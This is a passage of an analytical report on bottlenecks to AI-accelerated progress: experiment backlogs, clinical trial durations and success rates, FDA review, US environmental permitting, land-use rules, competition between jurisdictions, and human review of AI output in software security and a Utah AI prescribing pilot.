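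It is also uncertain how much overall progress would speed up if discoveries became more frequent. Suppose major discoveries drive half of biology's progress and become ten times as frequent, while all other research continues at its old pace. If the two kinds of work contribute independently, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If every discovery needs a matching amount of other work before anyone can use it, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Amodei's tenfold figure requires the other work to speed up too, and he argues that that work mostly follows from the major discoveries.

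He also distinguishes the speed of progress from the delay before the first results. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although 1,000 years in ten would be the same average speed. This is because researchers must repeat experiments and improve equipment a certain number of times, and each round takes time. If those rounds add up to a year for every new tool, nobody gets results in the first year, but thousands of projects run in parallel could still finish within ten.

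Amodei has kept to this view while making bolder public forecasts. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats that AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed may have to wait for the physical world. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, September 2026) reports his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. According to Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026), he made this conditional on AI being used at every stage of biomedical research and development. He was commenting on Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism, the kind of discovery his argument relies on.

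In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the timeline in the 2024 essay starts only once powerful AI exists. The investor forecast deserves less weight than the essay, because the essay gives reasons readers can check and the video was part of a share sale.

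### More ideas than scientists can test

The broadest evidence on where research now slows down comes from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 American and British researchers with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Scientists said AI saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that allows at most 21 percent more work. But 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

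Over the previous two years, 44 percent of the researchers had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

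These answers come from online panels, which may overrepresent enthusiastic AI users, and they record impressions rather than counts. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Science loses little if weak ideas go untested. About half of the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which would make some of the untested ideas less valuable.

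Records of AI use show a similar split between thinking and physical work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, a group that includes most physical tasks.

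If AI eliminated all research work except gathering data, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 3.5 times. The true limit varies by field and is probably higher, because AI can collect some data online. In Anthropic's scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science doubles with current AI and rises as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI does every nonphysical step. These fields are among those with the least laboratory work, so biology and chemistry should gain less from the same automation.

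### Would more laboratories clear the backlog?

A backlog of experiments can keep growing even when the shortage of laboratory capacity is small. If researchers think of 100 good experiments a year and can run 95, they fall further behind every year, but capacity for five more a year would stop the backlog from growing. Researchers also don't need to run every experiment they think of. A Google scientist told R&D World that the constraint was shifting from running experiments to choosing them, and AI workers that ranked ideas well could leave the worst ones untested.

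Companies are already investing in more laboratory capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory and moved beyond purely computational work. Public funding will matter too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If the number of ideas worth testing rose a hundredfold and laboratory capacity doubled every two years, capacity would take about 13 years to catch up, or half that time if it doubled every year.

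The survey is therefore better evidence of a shortage that investment can relieve than of a permanent limit. The lasting limit applies to long tests that each depend on the result of the one before, and it may produce no backlog. Five successive studies of mouse lifespans, at two and a half years each, take twelve and a half years even if every laboratory has room for more mice. AI workers could shorten that time only by skipping a study or finding an early sign of aging that reliably predicts how long the mice will live. To confirm that the sign is reliable, researchers would have to follow at least some mice until they die.

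## How much of a clinical trial can be shortened?

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must test it on people, which usually takes longer than all the earlier work. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. Making all the work before human trials instant would bring the average drug to patients only about 1.4 times faster. Recruiting patients more quickly could save more time, and choosing drugs that are more likely to work could matter more than either. The Covid-19 vaccines took only eleven months, but under conditions that exist for few other diseases.

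### From candidate to approval

Companies normally run trials in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests its effectiveness more rigorously in hundreds or thousands of patients. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, estimated averages for each stage.

| Stage | Average length | Time until the next stage begins | People per trial | Cost per drug | Share of drugs that pass |
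|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before human trials | 31 months | 31 months | – | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 17 months | 51 | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | 27 months | 235 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 26 months | 630 | $89 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 months | 16 months | – | $3 million | 88% |

Companies often begin one phase before the previous one ends, so the whole path takes 117 months, or almost ten years. About 86 of those months come after human trials begin. Costs are in 2018 dollars and cover all the trials a drug needs in each phase.

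Only one drug in eight that enters Phase 1 reaches the market. Developing an approved drug costs about $132 million, but the average rises to $845 million once it includes failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

### Where the time goes

To run a trial, a company first negotiates contracts with hospitals, obtains ethics approval and trains staff. It then recruits patients, treats and follows them, and analyzes the results. The schedule for rentosertib, a pill for scarring of the lungs, suggests how long recruitment takes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the drug's Phase 3 trial treated the first of about 320 patients in September 2026, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Each patient takes the drug for only a year. Most of the other two years is presumably for recruitment, which would mean that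 each of the 47 participating centers finds about one patient every four months.

Abundant AI labor would help most with paperwork and analysis. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh says he expects AI to speed up statistics and FDA documents, but not opening hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that nearly 90 percent of trials run late, largely because of recruitment. AI workers could search medical records for suitable patients and answer their questions, but patients would still have to agree, and clinics would need room for them.

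Follow-up is the part of a trial whose length is most clearly set by biology. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that more computing cannot make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that researchers learn sooner whether a drug works. Enrolling more patients can shorten follow-up to some extent. If a drug slows a steady decline, halving the follow-up halves the difference between treated and untreated patients, and researchers need about four times as many patients to detect it. Adding patients in this way fails if the drug takes a long time to act, and a short trial cannot reveal harms that appear late.

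The FDA's review is a smaller part of the wait than the trials. It averages 16 months, including the time companies take to answer questions. Brown and colleagues found that the FDA approved remdesivir, a Covid-19 treatment, 76 days after receiving the application. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* reports that between 2014 and 2018 the average review shortened by almost two months, while the clinical phases lengthened by nearly seven months. Cowen's concern that FDA approval would limit the supply of medicines therefore applies more to the trials the agency requires than to its own review.

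### If discovery and paperwork took no time

Sertkaya and Berger's averages do not divide trials into these steps. For a rough calculation, suppose that setup takes 10 percent of the 70 months from the start of Phase 1 to the FDA application, recruitment takes 50 percent, dosing and follow-up take 30 percent, and analysis takes 10 percent. Amdahl's law then gives the following speedups.

| What becomes instant | Total time to approval | Speedup |
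|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117 months | – |
| All work before human trials | 86 months | 1.4 times |
| Setup and analysis too, with a 76-day FDA review | 58 months | 2 times |
| Recruitment too | 23 months | 5 times |

The figure of 1.4 does not depend on the assumed division, although it rests on the generous assumption that animal studies take no time. The figure of 2 changes only moderately with the assumptions. It would rise to 2.6 if setup and analysis took twice as much of the 70 months and recruitment took correspondingly less.

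The wait for patients would be hardest to eliminate for rare diseases. After accounting for other factors, Brown and colleagues found that drugs with the FDA's rare-disease designation spent 1.5 years longer in development, despite having smaller trials. They suggest that difficulty finding patients may be one reason. But in the simple averages in the *Applied Clinical Trials* article, rare-disease drugs took nine months less than others, perhaps because many also qualify for faster FDA programs.

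The supply of trial participants is less of a limit for medicine as a whole. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply that companies enroll about 5,300 people for each approved drug, including those in trials of drugs that fail. At the recent rate of 40 new drugs a year, companies would enroll roughly 210,000 people a year. Ten times as many drugs would require about 2.1 million, fewer than one percent of Americans, but the trials would also need far more clinics and staff.

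### Why better candidates may matter more than speed

Doubling the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 would double the number of approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, but it would not get any single drug through trials faster. Spending on trials per approved drug would fall by only about a quarter, from $312 million to $233 million, because each approval would still need as many expensive Phase 3 trials.

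Patients could also get an effective drug much sooner. Suppose researchers test drugs for a disease one after another, learning from each failure. At today's success rates, they would average seven failures before a success, which would take about 25 years. If twice as many drugs passed Phase 2, the researchers would average three failures, which would take about 12 years. In practice, companies test several drugs at once, which shortens both waits.

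A company's choice of drugs depends on how well early tests on cells and animals predict results in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call this predictive validity and measure it as the correlation between drugs' scores on a test and how well the drugs would do in people. The test would rank the drugs perfectly at a correlation of one and no better than chance at zero.

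In much of the range studied, raising the correlation between test scores and results in people by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in people, and researchers take forward only the top scorer in every 1,000. If the correlation is 0.4, about 14 percent of their choices work. Testing ten times as many candidates for each choice raises this to 21 percent, while improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23 percent. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 35 percent, more than a hundredfold increase in testing would achieve at 0.4. When a test predicts poorly, a very high score is mostly luck, so a larger search mainly finds luckier candidates.

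Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose almost 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster and chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules. They suggest that the most predictive tests led to good treatments, leaving researchers to work on diseases for which the tests are worse. This is a hypothesis, since companies rarely measure these correlations, and other obstacles may also have raised costs. But it is a good reason to doubt that more drug candidates alone would produce many more medicines.

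AI workers could help most by inventing better tests. Checking each test's predictions against results in people would still take years at first, but a validated test could speed up every later project. Shaywitz adds that companies have a weak incentive to pay for this checking, because competitors can benefit from it too. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender whose co-authors include Scannell and Shaywitz, compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage. According to Shaywitz, raising the success rate in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, helped most.

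### How AI-designed drugs have fared

So far, AI-designed drugs have done well in Phase 1 trials but not clearly better than other drugs in Phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group, found that 80 to 90 percent passed Phase 1, compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent passed Phase 2, which the analysis calls comparable to the historical average. ProMarket reports that the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules.

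The 40 percent success rate in Phase 2 looks better against some benchmarks than others. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared it with a current industry average of 29 percent, but cautioned that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from 12 to 74 percent.

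The advantage of AI-designed drugs in Phase 1 may not come entirely from better design. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most of these drugs use well-understood biology and chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely. If the advantage is real and these drugs do as well as others in later phases, raising Phase 1 success from 60 to 85 percent would raise the overall success rate from 12.5 to about 18 percent. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than a tenfold increase in new medicines.

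By November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two Phase 3 trials, AIAIAI.FYI reports, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. In a trial against an existing pill that works in the same way, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on the existing pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. It is unclear whether zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and worked on a known target, and Nimbus's research chief rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

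Rentosertib is a clearer case, since AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show how patients would do over several years.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose early research took less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. It entered human trials in 2020, and its developers abandoned it in 2022. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that never got past an early trial. IntuitionLabs also cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled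 drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 but only eight had completed Phase 2, so there is still little evidence on whether they work better.

### What made the Covid-19 vaccines fast

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. The companies saved time by combining Phases 2 and 3 in one trial. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators examined data as they arrived. The designers also saved time by building on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the technology behind the vaccine.

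Overlapping these steps was expensive. The US government committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines, knowing that some might fail. Merck dropped both of its candidates in January 2021.

Starting Phase 3 before seeing Phase 2 results would be wasteful for most drugs because so many fail Phase 2. If companies did this for every drug, they would have to run about 2.8 times as many Phase 3 trials for each drug that passed Phase 2, and many more patients would receive drugs that did not work. If twice as many drugs passed Phase 2, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. Better predictions of which drugs work would therefore reduce failures and make overlapping the phases more affordable.

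Some steps could not overlap. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. The expected number of cases in the placebo group is

cases = people in the group × share who fall ill each month × months

The Pfizer–BioNTech trial enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. It began in late July, and by mid-November 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with eight in the vaccine group. Infection rates were high enough to give a clear answer within four months. If 0.5 percent of 20,000 unvaccinated people fall ill each month, 160 cases take about seven weeks to appear. If 0.5 percent fall ill each year, the same number takes 19 months. Adding volunteers shortens that wait in direct proportion,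 so vaccines for common infections are unusually easy to test quickly, unlike drugs for gradual memory loss.

The rapid trials left questions open about rare harms and long-term effects. A harm that affects one person in 50,000 would probably not have appeared among the 22,000 vaccinated volunteers, and doctors recognized the rare cases of heart inflammation only after millions of people had received mRNA vaccines. The companies also offered the vaccine to volunteers in the placebo group, which was fair to them but ended the long-term comparison.

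The pandemic may have helped other vaccine projects too. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* examined 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022 and found that 36 percent led to the next stage of development. The rate was highest in 2021, when funding and urgency were unusually high.

### Shortcuts and their risks to patients

When a disease progresses slowly, researchers can measure an earlier sign, called a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting for the outcome that matters to patients. The FDA's accelerated approval program accepts surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Brown and colleagues found that drugs in the program spent about three years less in development. Accelerated approval made blinatumomab, a leukemia drug, available to patients in December 2014, about two and a half years before its full approval in July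 2017.

Relying on a sign of disease is risky because a drug can improve the sign without helping the patient. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Regulators still face this problem with cancer. In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab for one form of lung cancer because the drug had initially failed to extend survival (Gardner 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). Two weeks later, another trial showed that ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the growth of lung cancer longer than a leading rival drug with chemotherapy (Gardner 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*). It was still uncertain whether ivonescimab lengthened patients' lives.

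Shared trial platforms test several drugs against one control group, which reduces setup time and the number of patients needed. Five separate trials with 300 people in each group need 3,000 people, while a platform testing the same five drugs needs 1,800. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial used this approach for hospitalized Covid-19 patients. Within about three months, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But because all the comparisons depend on the same controls, several useless drugs may look effective at once if that group happens to do unusually badly.

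Simulated control groups could halve recruitment. Researchers use past medical records to predict how patients would have fared without the drug, and then give the drug to everyone in the trial. But people who join trials are often healthier or better cared for than those in the records, which can make a drug that does nothing appear to work. Enrolling more people doesn't remove this bias, so patients could end up taking a useless drug. A safer method is to keep a real control group and use the predictions only to reduce random variation. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with actual outcomes, researchers need about 25 percent fewer patients.

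The FDA is also trying to shorten the wait before human trials. A program launched in September pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Under the original proposal, those institutions would help design and review the first trial in people (RAPS, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*). That could make safety reviews faster, but an institution that helped design a trial might overlook a danger to the volunteers. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, doubts that the reforms go far enough for the United States to catch up with China. The FDA is also short of staff, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

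A slower change, toward approving drugs on the basis of fewer studies, may have larger effects. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each approval declined between 2016 and 2024, and that since 2017 the most common number has been one. Relying on one study saves time and money but makes mistaken approvals more likely. Suppose a trial detects 90 percent of effective drugs and wrongly passes 2.5 percent of useless ones. If half the drugs tested work, about 3 percent of those that pass are useless. If only one in ten works, 20 percent of those that pass are useless, and requiring a second successful trial would reduce that to less than 1 percent. If AI workers filled trials with poorly chosen drugs, regulators would therefore have more reason to insist on a second trial.

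## How long can permits, laws and human approval hold output back?

A vote or a signature could remove permits, laws and required approvals overnight. A regulator can shorten the wait for a drug at once by accepting one trial instead of two, whereas nobody can make a disease progress faster. But these limits can also remain in place however much money or intelligence is available, because the people who could remove them may not want to. Full environmental reviews of large US projects typically took 2.2 years in 2024, down from 3.6 in 2019, so this kind of limit can shrink quickly. Yet rules against building homes have lasted for decades in some of the cities where homes are most expensive.

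### What a wait costs and what it protects

Some reviews catch serious errors. In 2019 the French nuclear regulator ordered repairs to faulty welds in steam pipes at the Flamanville 3 reactor, which added years to an already late project. The repairs were expensive, but a burst pipe in a working reactor could have cost far more.

Other waits protect nobody. US agencies must study a large project's environmental effects before deciding whether to approve it, and for years they had to wait at least 30 days between finishing the study and deciding. The median wait was 2.8 months and the average was 5.3, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Waiting longer cannot improve a finished study, although agencies may use some of the time to settle other matters.

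A delay can also be useful even if no one finds an error. People who live beside a planned power line need time to hear about it, meet and object, and they may accept a decision against them more readily after a fair hearing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Arvind Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. If it comes partly from procedures, an instant decision by a well-informed AI system could not fully replace a slow one by elected officials.

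The cost of waiting depends on how fast the economy is growing. If other investments return r a year, a review lasting d years costs a share 1 − e^(−rd) of the project's value. At a 5 percent return, 2.2 years costs about 10 percent. If the review's only benefit is finding fixable faults that would otherwise ruin the project, it is worth the wait when it finds one in more than about 10 percent of projects. At a 30 percent return, the same wait costs 48 percent, so the review would have to find such a fault in nearly half of all projects. Reviews that prevent harm to other people can justify longer waits.

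This supports Besiroglu's prediction that explosive growth would create strong pressure to relax rules. But the calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, while a homeowner facing a new power line may lose and receive none of the gain. A larger total gain gives that homeowner no reason to stop objecting unless someone compensates them.

### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, applies when a federal agency builds, funds or permits something. It requires agencies to consider environmental harm but does not forbid them from approving a harmful project. *NEPA Without CEQ*, a law journal article, explains that Congress required a "detailed statement" for major actions with significant effects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) describes three levels of review.

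| Level of review | When agencies use it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Kinds of action that normally have no significant effect | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | Effects probably not significant, or unknown | Legal limit of one year |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects likely | Legal limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex cases |

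Zapatka and Landau examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions. Many projects need no federal review, including most solar farms, because about 95 percent of US solar capacity is on private land. Zapatka and Landau also cite earlier research that found fewer than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement.

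Of the 1,903 full environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2024, 28 percent took two years or less, but 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process, did not try to identify what caused the longest delays. Its figures include periods when work stopped, sometimes because of the developer. They also count reviews in the year they finish, so they omit unfinished ones.

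The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that these reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau similarly point to financing, staffing and supply chains. The evidence supports this for the typical project, but there is less evidence about the largest ones. One long transmission line can matter more than hundreds of small projects, and the data leave out any line that a company never proposed because it expected opposition.

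If an economy needed many more large projects, the number of reviews agencies could finish might matter more than how long each one took. Developers who expect a two-year wait can apply two years early, if their designs don't change. But agencies completed only about 127 full statements a year between 2010 and 2024. AI workers could draft many more, though some wildlife surveys would still have to wait for the right season, and an official would have to take responsibility for each decision.

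### What Congress and the courts changed

Congress set page limits and the one- and two-year deadlines in 2023. Agencies must explain missed deadlines to Congress, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*. The page limits have had a modest effect, since 35 percent of energy-related statements completed since then still exceed 300 pages. The deadlines cannot explain most of the fall in review times, because much of it came before 2023. The share of statements finished within two years rose from 24 percent in 2019 to 41 percent in 2022, and was 41 percent again in 2024.

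A second amendment in 2025 lets developers pay a fee of 125 percent of a review's expected cost to get a one-year deadline for a full statement, though the review may not be faster in practice.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies must study in environmental reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes the decision, *Seven County*, as the court's first on the scope of these reviews in two decades. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal regulator for not examining the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The justices ruled that agencies need not study the effects of such separate projects, and told judges to defer more to agencies' choices.

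The ruling should make reviews shorter, because agencies have often added material to protect themselves against lawsuits. It will take time to measure the effect, since a typical statement begun after the ruling would not appear until 2027. But the ruling already shows that an institutional limit can change abruptly, whereas no engineering advance could remove two years of work from a turbine factory in one morning.

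### Homes and reactors

Land-use rules are a better example of a limit that lasts. Builders have known how to put apartments on expensive land for more than a century, but many cities allow only detached houses on most of it. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated in 2021 that such rules had raised the price of a house lot in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Seattle by at least a typical household's yearly income. Hsieh and Moretti calculated in 2019 that limits on housing in the most productive cities had kept workers away from better jobs and so cut US growth between 1964 and 2009 by more than a third. Other economists have since disputed that calculation, so the effect on housing costs is much more certain than the effect on growth.

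When a city changes its rules, construction can respond within a few years. Auckland, New Zealand, already had the land, builders and demand for more homes when it allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016. The number of homes approved each year roughly doubled within five years. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that after six years, rents for three-bedroom homes were more than a fifth lower than they would have been without the reform.

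Countries also differ greatly in how long they take to approve and build things. In the World Bank's last *Doing Business* survey, the procedures for building a standard warehouse took about 28 days in South Korea, 81 in the United States and 126 in Germany. The bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for some other countries.

Nuclear reactors show even larger gaps. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years from the start of construction to first supplying the grid, and a Finnish reactor of the same design took almost as long. China's first reactor of that design, at Taishan, took less than nine. The Chinese builders could learn from problems at the two European sites and had recently built other reactors, so permission explains only part of the difference. Even so, a country that matched the fastest builders could halve some lead times without any new technology.

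### The case for decades of delay

The best-known argument that AI's effects will unfold slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because managers first had to rearrange buildings, machines and jobs. By this reasoning, the pace of AI's effects depends on how quickly people, companies and laws can change, and better AI does little to speed that up.

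Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that getting access to a tool is much quicker than reorganizing work around it. This is their reply to the objection that hundreds of millions of people took up AI chatbots within a few years. But they don't defend every delay. Narayanan's slides list "runaway bureaucracy" as a danger alongside hasty adoption, and recommend policies that help AI spread.

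The slow spread of electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread if AI workers can do the reorganizing themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because people displaced by machine power could still turn to mental work. A new company staffed by AI workers would also have no old departments or habits to change. But it would still need the same licenses and permits as its rivals, so the case for decades of delay is strongest where the law requires a person's decision.

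Epoch AI argues that even if slow adoption meant automating the economy took 40 years, growth would probably still speed up greatly. But output could then rise a hundredfold without growth ever reaching 30 percent a year.

### Is intelligence what politics lacks?

Teslo (2026), who works on clinical trial policy, argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that political will is scarcer than intelligence. One example is "baby KJ", an infant saved by a gene-editing treatment designed for that one child. The scientists know how to make such treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulatory requirements, make this difficult. Similarly, better housing has been technically possible for decades, yet prices have risen.

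An employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI already beat professional debaters on some benchmarks and would soon be persuasive enough to overcome this kind of opposition. Teslo doubts that it will. Winning a debate is a weak test because listeners with nothing at stake lose nothing by changing sides, whereas a homeowner who expects a new building to lower the value of their house has a reason to stay unconvinced. The homeowner can also use AI to write objections and lawsuits. Persuasion would help more with opponents who misunderstand a project than with those who correctly expect to lose from it.

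Legislatures and agencies would also have to want such a tool. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock the idea that artificial general intelligence will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress, and compare that idea to alchemy. AI could still make reform easier, for example by designing compensation for people who would lose from a project.

### If one country says no

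Competition between governments could remove restrictions even where persuasion fails. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the use of robots but expects the construction boom to move to whichever US state or country allows them. If the United States refused and China did not, Binder argues, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the technology, and Binder expects that at least one would allow it.

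A small permissive region could change world growth quickly. Suppose places producing 5 percent of world output allowed full automation and doubled their output every year, while everywhere else grew 3 percent a year. World growth would pass 30 percent a year after about three years. If the permissive places started with only 1 percent of world output, it would take about five and a half years. The first doubling is slow in Binder's simulation, which would add several years to both figures.

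Teslo's evidence on medicine partly supports this. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drugmakers' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago, and Teslo cites China as a natural experiment in what faster trials can do. Much of the research could happen in China, so strict rules elsewhere did not stop it. This put pressure on American regulators, who plan to speed up early trials partly in response.

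Competition between jurisdictions works best for things that can move, such as factories and data centers. It does little for a power line that must cross a particular valley or a hospital that treats local patients. Cheap housing in Texas has drawn many people away from California for decades, but San Francisco still builds few homes. A permissive country would also need equipment from countries that might not sell it. TSMC's dominance in advanced chips, for example, would give Taiwan and its allies considerable power over who could expand.

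Governments can also see and regulate the huge data centers that train the most advanced AI. Epoch AI thinks this makes AI easier to restrict than many earlier technologies, though less so as training becomes cheap enough for more groups to afford. Binder's argument is therefore better evidence against a permanent worldwide stop than against a ten-year delay.

### People who check the work

Human attention can limit output even where no law requires an approval, because someone must check what AI workers produce. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a person who only checks can get through at most ten times as much work as they could do themselves. Raising output further requires checking a smaller share of the work or checking it faster.

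Software security already has this problem. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of possible security flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported the count in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
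| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Fixed by the software's maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the models found about 91 possible flaws a day and the firms reviewed about 27. These rates are approximate because the two counts may not cover exactly the same models. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if the models found nothing new. Fixing the flaws looks even slower than human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports by November and were fixing about three flaws a day.

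Reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, so they check about 17 to catch one false alarm. They also judge how serious each flaw is and write the report. Without them, overworked maintainers would have to do that sorting, so review is useful even though it takes up scarce experts' time while real flaws go unfixed. Some maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings anyway, and Anthropic has sent 3,225 reports directly. A sensible compromise would be to review every finding from a new model, then only a sample once the model has proved reliable.

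### Loosening review in stages

Utah is trying this approach in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for a company while the state watches the results. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, says the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of the program.

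| Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterward | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A monthly sample of 10 percent, plus every side effect or referred case | – |

To advance, the AI system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time, cause no serious harm, and receive the state's written approval. Physician reviews fall from two per patient to one for every ten patients, apart from problem cases, so the same number of physicians could oversee up to 20 times as many patients.

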